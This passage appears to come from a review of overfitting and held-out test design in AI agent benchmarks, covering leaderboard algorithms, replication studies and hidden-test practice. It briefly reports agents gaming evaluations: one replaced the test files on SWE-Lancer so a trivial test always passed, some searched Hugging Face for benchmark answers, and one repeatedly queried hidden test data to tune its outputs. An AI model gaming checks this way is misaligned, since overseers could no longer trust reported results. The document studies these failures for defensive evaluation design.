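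Real variants are rarely independent. Two versions of a prompt mostly pass and fail the same tasks, so their scores rise and fall together, and picking the best one inflates the score less. If the errors of any two variants have a correlation of ρ, the inflation is √(1 − ρ) times as large as for independent variants. Independent agents with a 50% success rate would disagree on half the tasks. If the 20 variants disagree on only a tenth of them, ρ is 0.8 and the expected best score on 100 tasks drops from 59% to 54%, the same reduction as using five times as many tasks. On 500 tasks, the inflation for such similar variants is about 1.9 points, which is small but could account for all of a reported 2-point gain.

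Variants usually differ in quality too, so choosing the highest score does find better agents. Suppose the 20 variants' true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and their scores on 100 tasks have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The winner will score about 63% on average but have a true rate of about 57%, so half of its lead over the average variant is real. With 500 tasks, more than four fifths of the lead is real. An inflated score can therefore still lead the developer to a good agent, but measuring how good that agent is requires different tasks.

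### A limit for variants fixed in advance

These are averages, and an unlucky developer could do worse. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, limits how much worse. For one agent fixed before anyone sees a result, the probability that its score on *n* tasks is more than ε away from its true rate is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*). With *k* such agents, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting this total equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

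ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n*).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores are within ε of the true rates, including the score of whichever agent the developer picks. For 500 tasks and δ = 0.05, ε is about 6 percentage points for one agent, 8 for 20 agents and 10 for 1,000. Trying all thousand variants on a written list, rather than just one, therefore increases the margin of error by only about 4 points.

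### When each result guides the next change

The limit holds only if the list of agents is fixed before the first result comes in. Developers usually choose what to try next based on the last result, which is called adaptive reuse. Suppose each test tells them only whether the last change helped. After one answer there are two agents they might build next, after two answers there are four, and after *T* answers there are 2^*T*. They build only one of these, but the quirks of the tasks influence which one, so the limit has to cover them all.

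Replacing *k* with 2^*T* in the formula gives a limit of 13 points for 20 yes-or-no answers on 500 tasks, and 27 points for 100 answers. Full scores reveal more than yes-or-no answers. A score on 500 tasks can take 501 values, so 20 successive scores raise the limit to 36 points. According to *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of adaptive questions under ordinary scoring, but only with the logarithm of the number of questions when they are fixed in advance.

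A limit of this kind is the largest the error could be, and a typical developer's error might be much smaller. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack that produces large errors. The host of a competition keeps the answers to some yes/no questions secret and tells participants only their scores. A participant submits many sets of random answers, discards every set that scored below half, and combines the rest by majority vote on each question. Each remaining set happens to be slightly better than chance on these particular questions, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

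The inflation grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of questions. On 500 questions, the best of 500 random submissions would score about 57% and the majority vote about 71%, although the true accuracy of both is 50%. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the combined submission did well on the 4,000 labels used for the public score but no better than chance on the other 8,000.

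Reusing the same tasks can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an analyst whose method looks careful. Each case has 10,000 attributes, all random numbers, and a random yes/no label unrelated to them. The analyst measures how each attribute correlates with the label in 10,000 training cases and in 10,000 held-out cases, and keeps the attribute only if both correlations are large enough and have the same sign. The analyst then predicts the label by a vote among the 500 remaining attributes with the largest training correlations.

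This classifier scored over 63% on the held-out cases, although no classifier can truly beat 50% on such data. The held-out data had been used in the selection, so it was no longer an independent test. An agent developer might do much the same by testing 30 small prompt changes one at a time and merging every change that raised the score.

### Two ways to reveal less

Both groups of researchers proposed that a host can prevent overfitting by revealing less information about the test, because a developer can only adapt to what the host reveals.

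Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but query the held-out data only through an algorithm. For each question, such as how accurate a classifier is, the algorithm compares the answers from the two sets. If they differ by less than a threshold with a little random noise added, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

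Dwork and colleagues repeated their simulation with a threshold of 4 points, and the false 63% disappeared. In a second version, 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier. But their proof requires far more data than the simulation used. Under its formula, guaranteeing answers within 10 points over 100 questions, with 95% probability and a budget of only one, requires about 1.4 million held-out examples.

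Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for public leaderboards. It works as follows:

1. The host scores a new submission on the hidden data.
2. If the score beats the participant's previous best by more than a fixed step, the host publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step, and it becomes the new best.
3. Otherwise the host shows the previous best again.

On the Ladder, a participant whose new version is slightly better sees the same number as one whose new version is much worse. With a step of 5 points, there can be at most about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, however many submissions anyone makes. A participant's history therefore consists only of which submissions were improvements and what they scored, so there are far fewer than 2^*k* possible histories and far fewer agents for the limit to cover. The guaranteed error grows with the cube root of log(*k*)/*n*, whereas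 the error from the majority-vote attack on an ordinary leaderboard grows with √(*k*/*n*). However, the Ladder guarantees an accurate figure only for the best submission so far.

The right step is hard to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. This version counts a submission as an improvement if its lead over the previous best exceeds one standard error of the paired difference. On a 500-task benchmark where the old and new agents disagree on 50 tasks, the new one must win at least 29 of them. This test is lenient, roughly equivalent to a p-value of 0.15, but it stopped the majority-vote attack in simulation. Blum and Hardt also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's because there had been little overfitting to prevent.

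The Ladder has weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the amount of data it needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, and *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents an attack that works better on earlier leaderboard algorithms than on the one the paper proposes. The Ladder's proof also guarantees little for small benchmarks, since with 100 submissions on 500 tasks it allows the best published score to be wrong by about 40 points. Kaggle already limited how often people could submit, which is a cruder way to restrict what participants learn from the leaderboard.

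Blum and Hardt suggest that their algorithm, the Ladder, helps explain why overfitting is often mild even without any special defence. A researcher who looks at a test score only to see whether the latest version is well above the previous best is in effect running the Ladder.

### Lower scores, same ranking

By the late 2010s, researchers had tuned image classifiers for almost a decade on the same two public test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). To find out how much of the progress was real, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). They took the images from the original sources and followed the original labelling instructions.

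Every model was less accurate on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. The models' ranking hardly changed, so the drop doesn't prove overfitting. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to 1.69 additional points on the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues split the fall in scores into three parts: random sampling, which could explain only about a point either way; the adaptivity gap, which is the inflation from tuning on the test set; and the distribution gap, which is a systematic difference between the old and new images. The latest models fell the least, even though their designers had years of earlier results to learn from, which suggests that tuning was not the main cause. One of the best CIFAR-10 models lost 2.9 points, while an older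 method based on random features lost 12.5. Recht and colleagues could also recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest of their candidate images. Scores probably fell because the new test sets were slightly harder, despite the effort to match them to the old ones.

The old test set was therefore still useful for choosing between image classifiers, but not for judging whether one would reach 80% accuracy on new photographs. Any shortfall would have had little to do with overfitting. The ranking was less reliable among models with similar scores. The model in first place on ImageNet came third on the new images, and the one in fourth place came first.

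Kaggle competitions allow a cleaner test because both sets of scores come from the same data distribution. Kaggle randomly splits each test set into a public part, used for scores during the competition, and a private part, used to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores in 120 competitions. Among the competitions scored by plain accuracy, the most popular had 35,247 submissions and almost 250,000 examples in its public part.

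Roelofs and colleagues found little overfitting. In most of the 34 accuracy competitions, the average gap between public and private scores was between −2 and +2 points, and positive and negative gaps were about equally common. An average over all submissions could hide overfitting at the top, so they also looked at the top tenth, where some competitions did show inflated public scores. In one of the four largest competitions, the gap was about 1 point, at an accuracy of around 55%. Using a more sensitive statistical test, they found more gaps than chance alone would produce, especially among the top submissions, although the test relied on idealised assumptions.

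Roelofs and colleagues deliberately did not count changes in rank, because when hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, their ranks can change by chance between the public and private parts of the test set even if nobody has overfitted.

Later evidence on automated tuning is a little less reassuring. *Overtuning* is overfitting that happens while an algorithm searches for a model's best settings. According to *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025), about 60% of tuning runs showed none, and it was more common with neural networks than with simple linear models. The effect was usually mild, but in some cases the search chose settings that did worse on new data than the ones it started with.

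### Strategies that fit into 32 tokens

AI agents can now do this kind of tuning themselves, which makes it easier to study why it causes so little overfitting. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, June 2026) tested one explanation. A researcher may look at thousands of scores, but the resulting strategy is often a short list of familiar choices, such as a type of network and a learning rate. If a few words can convey the whole strategy to another expert, it can't contain much information about the quirks of particular test examples.

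The experiment used separate copies of Claude Opus. One, the explorer, edited a training script, trained a model and received the model's score on a validation set, the examples used for repeated testing. It did this up to several hundred times. Whenever it reached a new best score, another agent read its records and summarized the strategy in a prompt of at most 32 or 64 tokens. A third agent, the reproducer, then tried to build an equally good model from that prompt and the training data, without access to the validation examples, the explorer's code or any scores.

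One 64-token prompt listed a small language model to fine-tune, a learning rate, a batch size and a few other settings. Other prompts used shorthand that only a specialist could read.

The eight datasets covered census incomes, synthetic gene data, the sentiment of film reviews, two kinds of image classification, image generation, language modelling and human preferences between chatbot answers. The explorers reached 41 new best results. With 32 tokens, the reproducers matched 38 of them, meaning their validation results were no more than 5% worse in relative terms. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. With 64 tokens, the reproducers also matched 38. Reproducers given a blank prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts were passing on what the explorer had learned. One language-model strategy with about 30 non-standard choices still worked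 when compressed to 16 tokens, but not to 8.

The explorers' scores on a separate held-out set also stayed close to their validation scores on all eight datasets, which is direct evidence that the explorers had not overfitted. The 32-token result alone doesn't guarantee this, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are so many possible 32-token prompts that the formula allows an error of about 20 points even with 5,000 examples. Bertran and colleagues consider the formula much too pessimistic, since it counts every meaningless string of tokens as a possible strategy.

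A second experiment gave a firmer result by restricting what the explorer could see. After each attempt, the explorer received one bit indicating whether the model had beaten the previous best, which is a stricter form of the Ladder. On all eight datasets, these explorers did at least as well on held-out data as those that saw full scores, so the extra detail in the full scores was apparently of little use.

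One-bit feedback also makes it possible to prove a limit on the error for the explorer's own models. With at most 50 attempts, the seventh improvement can occur in about 14 million patterns, far fewer than the 2^50 possible sequences of 50 answers. For 5,000 examples and 95% confidence, the limit is 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. A sharper formula for classification gave limits of 0.6 to 2.5 points across the five classification datasets. The actual gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were 0.0 to 1.9 points.

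Then Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorers that validation performance was all that mattered and let them read the validation examples and labels. For some datasets they also cut the validation set to as few as 200 examples or added wrong labels. The explorers soon began to train on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result beat the held-out result by more than 10% in relative terms.

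If such gains come from particular examples, a reproducer without those examples should lose the gains. In this experiment, reproducers with 128-token prompts did fall short of the explorer by more than 5% at all 38 overfitted checkpoints, and at 6 of the other 64. As a test for overfitting, compression thus had a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

These impressive figures come from a rather easy case. Training on the test data is about as blatant as overfitting gets, and the reproducers had instructions to ignore any advice to use validation data. The 102 checkpoints also came from a limited number of runs, so they aren't all independent trials. Overfitting might be much harder to detect when a developer adapts to a benchmark over months without ever copying an answer.

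### How much of this carries over to agent benchmarks

The most obvious difference is size, since every validation set in the compression study's ordinary runs had at least 5,000 examples. With the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all the limits would be about 3.2 (√10) times as wide. The guarantee for one-bit feedback would go from 2.4–4.7 points to 7.5–14.9, too wide to confirm most improvements a developer would care about.

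In their study of Kaggle competitions, Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting. Five of their 34 accuracy competitions had unusually large gaps between public and private scores. One had a faulty split, and the other four had small test sets: one had 90 public examples, two had 100 and 209 private examples respectively, and one had about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these competitions aside as outliers, partly because small test sets give noisy scores, which makes the gaps weak evidence of overfitting. But these competitions most resemble agent benchmarks, and the reassuring conclusion about overfitting comes from the others.

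Developers using a public agent benchmark also see much more than a score. They can read every task, see which ones the agent failed and study each failed attempt step by step. Kaggle contestants never see the correct answers, and the explorers in the main experiments never saw any validation examples. The pass/fail results of one run on 500 tasks contain up to 500 bits of information, compared with one bit per attempt under the strict Ladder. In this respect, ordinary agent development is closer to the experiment in which Bertran and colleagues induced overfitting than to the ones where they found none.

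The explorers produced trained models and, without access to the validation examples, had no basis for writing rules about particular ones. The developer produces a harness, which can contain such rules. "Run the tests before submitting" fits easily into 32 tokens and would probably help on new coding tasks, but a table of stored patches or a collection of procedures for the pages of one imitation shop would not fit. The argument that short strategies don't overfit therefore doesn't show that a long harness avoids overfitting.

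Incentives may also matter. Kaggle awards prizes based on private scores, so a contestant who overfits to the public scores is likely to lose. Agent developers who advertise a public score don't have this reason to avoid overfitting.

Contamination can raise the score of even a very short harness. All these limits assume that the agent gets information about the test only through the feedback. If the language model memorised the solutions during training, as OpenAI found with some SWE-bench Verified tasks, a ten-word prompt may be enough to make it reproduce them. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their study. They banned pretrained models whose training data might overlap with the test, and they suggest using datasets collected after the model's training ended.

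Some of the reasons to expect little inflation do apply to agents. Versions of the same agent tend to pass and fail the same tasks, so picking the best version inflates the score less. Mania and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019 about image classifiers, whose predictions were often nearly identical. The majority-vote attack depends on random guesses being right half the time, and a random patch will almost never fix a bug. To gain much on a coding benchmark without improving the agent, a developer has to use information about the solutions, which is harder to do by accident.

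Selection alone also can't explain a large improvement. GPT-4 went from 2.7% to 28.3% on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite with a better harness. If that harness had been the best of a million variants, all fixed in advance, the error would be at most 17 points, and the true rate would still be at least 11%. Theory can't establish whether a 2-point gain after a few weeks of tuning on the same tasks is real. The only way to find out is to run both versions of the agent on tasks that nobody used for tuning.

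## What has to be held out, and how should a hidden test set be run?

In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor and colleagues propose that the more general an agent is meant to be, the more its held-out tasks should differ from those its developers can see. For a web agent tuned on one online shop, a held-out task could be another question about that shop, the same question after the site is redesigned, or a booking on a travel site.

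### Four levels of generality

A distribution-specific benchmark covers one kind of task, such as US grade-school maths problems, and relies on future cases looking like past ones. For this kind of benchmark, holding out more problems from the same source is enough.

A task-specific benchmark also covers one kind of task, such as booking a flight or fixing a software bug, but the conditions of the task may change. An agent that books flights is of little use if it fails when the airline redesigns its site, so the held-out samples should come from a shifted distribution. ScienceWorld, a text game about elementary science, does this by changing the objects and starting locations. SWE-bench does not meet this standard in the survey because its held-out repositories resemble the ones used for training. Kapoor and colleagues suggest adding repositories in languages other than Python.

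Domain-general benchmarks are supposed to cover any task in a domain, such as the web or the home, so their test sets need tasks that don't appear in training. ALFWorld tests agents on household chores in rooms they haven't seen, but the chores belong to the same six types as the training chores. Kapoor and colleagues would withhold some of the six types. Mind2Web, a web benchmark, meets their standard because it withholds two categories of website.

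At the most general level, one agent has to work in unrelated domains, such as web browsing and robotics, so the benchmark should hold out entire domains. Kapoor and colleagues aren't sure such benchmarks are needed, since combining several domain-general ones might be enough. *The Open Agent Leaderboard* is a recent attempt to test whether one agent can handle many different jobs, each with its own tools and rules. But because everything about it is open, a good score doesn't show how well an agent would do in a domain its developers hadn't prepared for.

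It isn't clear which level of generality WebArena is meant to test. It lacks the altered sites that a task-specific benchmark needs, and it also lacks the unfamiliar sites and tasks, such as booking a train, that a domain-general benchmark needs.

### How many benchmarks have suitable held-out tasks

In the 2024 preprint, Kapoor and colleagues sorted 17 agent benchmarks into these levels and found that five had held-out tasks of the right kind. In the 2025 journal version, they extended the survey to 33 benchmarks and found that eight had suitable held-out tasks.

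| Level | What to hold out | Suitable, 2024 | Suitable, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-specific | Samples from the same distribution | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Task-specific | Samples from a shifted distribution | 3 of 6 | 4 of 10 |
| Domain-general | Whole tasks | 1 of 8 | 3 of 18 |
| General-purpose | Whole domains | 0 of 2 | 0 of 3 |

The share of benchmarks with suitable tasks was similar in both surveys, at 29% in the first and 24% in the second, which had a larger sample. Benchmarks with the broadest aims were the least likely to have suitable tasks in both.

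Kapoor and colleagues also report that seven of the first 17 benchmarks, and 17 of the 33, had no held-out set and no plan for one. But they note in their detailed tables that the MINT and τ-bench teams intended to add new tasks, which leaves five of the 17 and 15 of the 33 with no plan at all.

These counts involve judgement, because Kapoor and colleagues often had to guess which level a benchmark's authors had in mind. They also chose benchmarks from existing collections and ones they already knew, rather than sampling at random. A held-out set could count as suitable without being secret, though they recommend secrecy as a further step.

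A later review, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), covered a different group of 17 benchmarks, mostly ones that large AI companies had used in announcing their models. It assessed ten of these with a checklist that includes protection against contamination and a plan for regular updates. SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, and BIRD, a set of database questions, both had a private test set but no plan for updates. The checklist doesn't cover whether the private tasks differ enough from the public ones, so its results can't be used to update the earlier counts.

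### Who should prevent shortcuts?

Kapoor and colleagues assign this responsibility more to benchmark builders than to agent builders, mainly because a benchmark has to be designed only once, while someone would have to check every agent separately. Agent builders may also have other aims. STeP's developers, who gave the web agent fixed procedures for WebArena's sites, set out to solve tasks they knew in advance, which is reasonable even if the resulting score misleads someone choosing a web agent.

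Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks by replacing the benchmark's test files with a test that always passes. The private test set did not protect against this, because the same trick would work on private tasks. The builders could block it for every agent by keeping agents away from the test files.

But even careful builders miss defects. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports an outside audit of an agent benchmark that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed over several rounds. The audit found 12 defects, which the creators confirmed.

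Checking agents has also become easier since 2024, because language models can read the logs. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor et al.) used this method on 21,730 attempts by agents at nine benchmarks and found that some agents had searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a website that hosts datasets, instead of solving the task. This behaviour is hard to rule out in advance for any task that requires web access, but it is easy to spot in a log.

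Benchmark builders also can't make people use the held-out set. GAIA, a benchmark of questions for general assistants, has a private test split, but the research community evaluates on the public validation split, according to *VeRO* (2026), which uses GAIA to study agents that improve other agents. Kapoor and colleagues are probably right about who should close the loopholes, but someone still has to inspect the runs, and the people reporting scores have to use the hidden tasks.

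### Private tasks that the organiser runs

The most direct way to keep tasks hidden is for the organiser to run every agent itself. Developers who never see the tasks can't store answers or write procedures for them. ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning benchmarks from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is a well-documented example. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles on coloured grids, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 fully private evaluation tasks. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and scores agents by how few actions they take compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, lists 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 fully private games.

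The foundation sends semi-private tasks over the internet to commercial models, whose owners could in principle keep them. It shares the fully private tasks with only a few partners and uses them to decide the winners of its competition.

Running everything is expensive. ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000 and bases each score on a single run, so noise between runs directly affects the score. Even this limit seems hard to keep, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that one run on the semi-private games cost $26,000.

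Cost and the wish to limit exposure of the test set also restrict who gets tested. ARC Prize accepts commercial services on its main leaderboard only if they earn more than $10 million a month, on the theory that a company with many customers has reason to build a model that works beyond the benchmark.

Most researchers therefore use the public tasks. *Schema* (2026), which presents an agent for exploring unknown environments, reports results on the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games because the other games aren't available for general academic use. *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026) bases its final comparison on the same 400 public tasks used to choose its settings, and acknowledges that the scores may be too high as a result. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports nearly perfect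 results on the 25 public games but warns that performance on the hidden ones is unknown. A hidden set that few people can use protects the official leaderboard but not most published research.

With a hidden test set, outsiders have to trust the organiser. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI companies, but says that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and that staff with a stake in a company take no part in decisions about it. An academic panel reviews the policy, but not each result. Outsiders also can't check the hidden tasks for mistakes, which is a concern because people have found many errors in public benchmarks.

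Two scores on the same hidden set may still not be comparable, because the harnesses can differ. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry notes forward. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for preserving the model's reasoning between requests, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Many reports, including TNW's own, compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8% from the standard harness.

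### Hiding tasks from the model's owner

Most evaluators reach commercial models through an online service, so the company that owns the model receives every prompt. The usual protection is an agreement not to store them. ARC Prize requires one from every provider, and *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy benchmark for agents that operate screens, does not run its private set without an adequate guarantee. These agreements prevent deliberate use of the tasks only if the company keeps its word, and a logging mistake can still cause prompts to be stored.

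Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tried a technical solution, a secure enclave. This is a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory, so that even the company operating it can't read the contents. It works as follows:

1. Both sides check a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave, which tells them what it will do with their data.
2. The model's owner uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the prompts. If either side wants to hide part of its code, that part can call only approved functions that have no way to send data out.
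3. The enclave runs the evaluation, returns only overall results and shuts down.

They used it to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium. The protection fails if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude to break it. Google owned both the model and the cloud in this pilot, so the evaluators were relying on the chip manufacturers not to collude with Google. The pilot also used plain prompts. An agent that browses live websites would need an outside connection, but the enclave is designed to keep data in.

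### Limits on submissions and feedback

An organiser can also let developers run their own agents and submit only the answers. This is much cheaper, but developers learn something about the hidden answers from each score.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that could ask a server to score its predictions on the hidden test data, with no limit on the number of requests. The agent, which used GLM-5.2, had to build classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. It wrote a loop that tried different cut-off values, sent each set of predictions to the server and kept the value with the highest test accuracy. It called the server 128 times, and one of the final cut-offs was 0.99992. The classifiers were legitimate, but much of their reported lead over earlier methods came from fitting the cut-offs to the test data. An automated judge marked the result as valid.

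CritPt, a benchmark of 70 research-level physics problems, has stricter rules. According to *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (2025), developers have to submit answers to all 70 problems at once, they see only the share that was correct, and each account can submit ten times a day. A developer can still check a single answer by submitting it with 69 nonsense ones, since the score then shows whether it is right. One account could check ten answers a day this way, or 3,650 a year, and more with extra accounts. Because the questions are public, a developer could also pay physicists to solve them.

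The Ladder algorithm would reveal less about the hidden test set because it publishes only clear improvements. But with 70 problems, few improvements are large enough to be clear, so honest developers would also learn little.

Teams that keep their own hidden tasks can also have too few of them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a system in which some AI agents improve others. It splits the tests once, shows the agents only the development part and reports a single pass rate for the rest. On the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on 81 development cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. The team considers this its one defensible claim that an improvement carried over to held-out cases, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is a net gain of only two cases, which could easily be chance. The other suites had only four to eight held-out cases, so one case was worth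 12 to 25 points. For suites of fewer than 20 cases, the team skips the held-out set.

### New and refreshed tasks

An organiser can keep making new tasks instead of guarding old ones. A model can't have memorised a task written after its training data ended. With older public tasks, the risk of memorisation is considerable. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave models problems from HumanEval and checked whether they went on to write out other problems from the test. MiMo-V2.5-Base reproduced 73.8% of the test set, compared with 9.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

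This protection expires as newer models arrive. The public ARC-AGI-3 games were new to every model when they came out, but GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol came out later and may have been trained on them. A recent date also doesn't help if the agent can search the web during the test. A coding task built from last week's bug fix in a public project may be too recent for the training data, but the fix is easy to look up because it went online as soon as the maintainers accepted it.

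Refreshing tasks also makes scores harder to compare over time. If agents score 60% on one month's tasks and 50% on the next month's, the agents may be worse at new tasks, or the new tasks may be harder. Running one unchanged agent on every batch helps distinguish these explanations. Each batch has to be large enough to separate agents with similar scores.

Some organisers generate tasks automatically, which solves the problem of small test sets. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) has 41 families of electrical engineering problems and can produce a new case in each from a secret random seed. Three agents attempted one public and one new case per family, and all three did at least as well on the new cases. There was no sign of memorisation, but the agents were already close to the maximum score and the new cases may have been slightly easier. The new cases also come from the same distribution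 as the public ones, so they would expose an agent that had stored the public answers, but not one with a special procedure for each family.

Frequent change conflicts with another recommendation in Zhu and colleagues' checklist, to freeze the environment on release. Freezing prevents failures like those in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use in which some tasks used live websites. When the sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks for the Chrome browser stopped working properly, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 points. An organiser can meet both aims by freezing each version and replacing it as a whole. ARC Prize does roughly this by releasing a new benchmark about once a year.

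### Withheld websites, repositories and games

To test whether an agent depends on details of familiar websites, the organiser has to withhold whole sites, or whole repositories in coding, because new tasks on the same sites don't test this. WebLINX, a benchmark of web navigation by conversation, withholds websites from unseen categories and geographic regions, where a fixed procedure for one site's menus doesn't help an agent.

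With this method, the withheld tasks usually come from only a few sites, so they may carry less information than the same number of independent tasks. The withheld sites also need to be meaningfully different from the others, which is hard to define. The developers of ARC-AGI-3 considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined.

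ARC Prize worried about similarity between public and private tasks because of what had happened with the earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks. A company can do well on private puzzles it has never seen if it has a model generate millions of similar ones, checks the solutions automatically and trains on the results. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's usual number code for colours in its reasoning (3 for green, for example), although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the benchmark. This shows that the model had learned the public format, but not that it had seen private tasks or trained on generated ones. It is still a reason to make the private games different from the public ones, as ARC Prize did for ARC-AGI-3.

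The foundation also hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, so the example shows that gains carried over to one new game and not to another. The foundation, however, takes it as evidence that gains on familiar games don't carry over to new ones.

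### What the gap between public and hidden scores means

An organiser with both public and hidden tasks can look for overfitting by comparing a model's scores on the two sets. This works best when the sets are matched. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, draws 500 test questions and 498 public ones in the same way, so a model that does much better on the public ones has probably seen them. It also keeps 672 questions in reserve to replace the test if it leaks. Even with sets of this size, the difference between two scores near 70% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a gap of less than about 6 points could easily be due to chance.

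*Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) reports 76.1% on the benchmark's public evaluation tasks and 72.9% on the semi-private ones. The 3.2-point gap is smaller than the standard error of the semi-private score alone, which is about 4 points if each of the 120 tasks counts as a pass or a fail. Land also had to run the semi-private tasks in a mode where OpenAI stored no data and the model could not call tools. OpenAI's service was also unstable at the time. The semi-private score may therefore be lower partly because the security measures changed the agent.

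ARC Prize accepts a result on ARC-AGI-2 only if the public and semi-private scores are within 3 points of each other. By the same calculation, an agent with no overfitting would fail this check about 45% of the time from random variation in the semi-private score alone. The limit is 10 points for ARC-AGI-1 and 15 for ARC-AGI-3.

For ARC-AGI-3, it isn't clear whether agents should score higher on the public games or the hidden ones. In its paper, the foundation describes the public games as easier than the private ones, but in its current testing policy it describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and expects agents to do better on the hidden set. If the policy is right, an agent could overfit to the public games and still score lower on them. Making the hidden games different gives a better test of generality, but the gap between the scores then no longer measures overfitting. An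 organiser who wants to measure both needs two hidden sets, one that matches the public tasks and one that deliberately differs from them.

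## Do gains from tuning an agent carry over to new tasks?

In several experiments from 2026, researchers tuned an agent on one group of tasks and tested it on another. In most of them, a program did the tuning. Overfitting is easier to study this way than when a developer makes small changes over months, because the program records every edit and score.

### How a program tunes a harness

Automatic tuning usually repeats four steps:

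1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks with the current harness.
2. A language model, called the proposer, reads the records of those attempts, often with the grader's output.
3. The proposer edits the harness's prompts, tools, memory or control code.
4. The program keeps the new version if it passes some check, usually a higher score, and starts again.

The weights of the agent's language model don't change, but information about the tasks enters the harness at two steps. Step 4 adds very little, because the decision to keep or discard an edit is a single yes or no. Step 2 adds far more, because the proposer can read file names, error messages and sometimes the expected output, and can copy any of it into the prompt. An automatic optimiser that reads failed attempts is therefore more like a developer who reads every task than like the agents in Bertran and colleagues' compression study.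 Those agents saw only scores, and they avoided overfitting.

### Lessons that name the task

*Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) compared three optimisers on hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. All three started with the same GPT-5.5 agent. In the first phase, each optimiser could run the agent 200 times on 12 tasks. The tuned agents then attempted each of those 12 tasks and ten new ones twice. In the second phase, each optimiser got another 200 runs and could use all 22 tasks.

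The optimisers differ in what they can edit. GEPA rewrites only the prompt. Meta Harness has a coding agent edit the harness's code. RELAI-VCL can edit any part of the harness, but rejects edits that make the agent fail tasks it used to pass. The published percentages correspond to the following numbers of successful attempts.

| Agent | 12 tuning tasks, after phase 1 (of 24) | 10 new tasks, after phase 1 (of 20) | All 22 tasks, after phase 2 (of 44) |
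|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| GEPA | 17 | 7 | 32 |
| Meta Harness | 16 | 14 | 26 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 13 | 34 |

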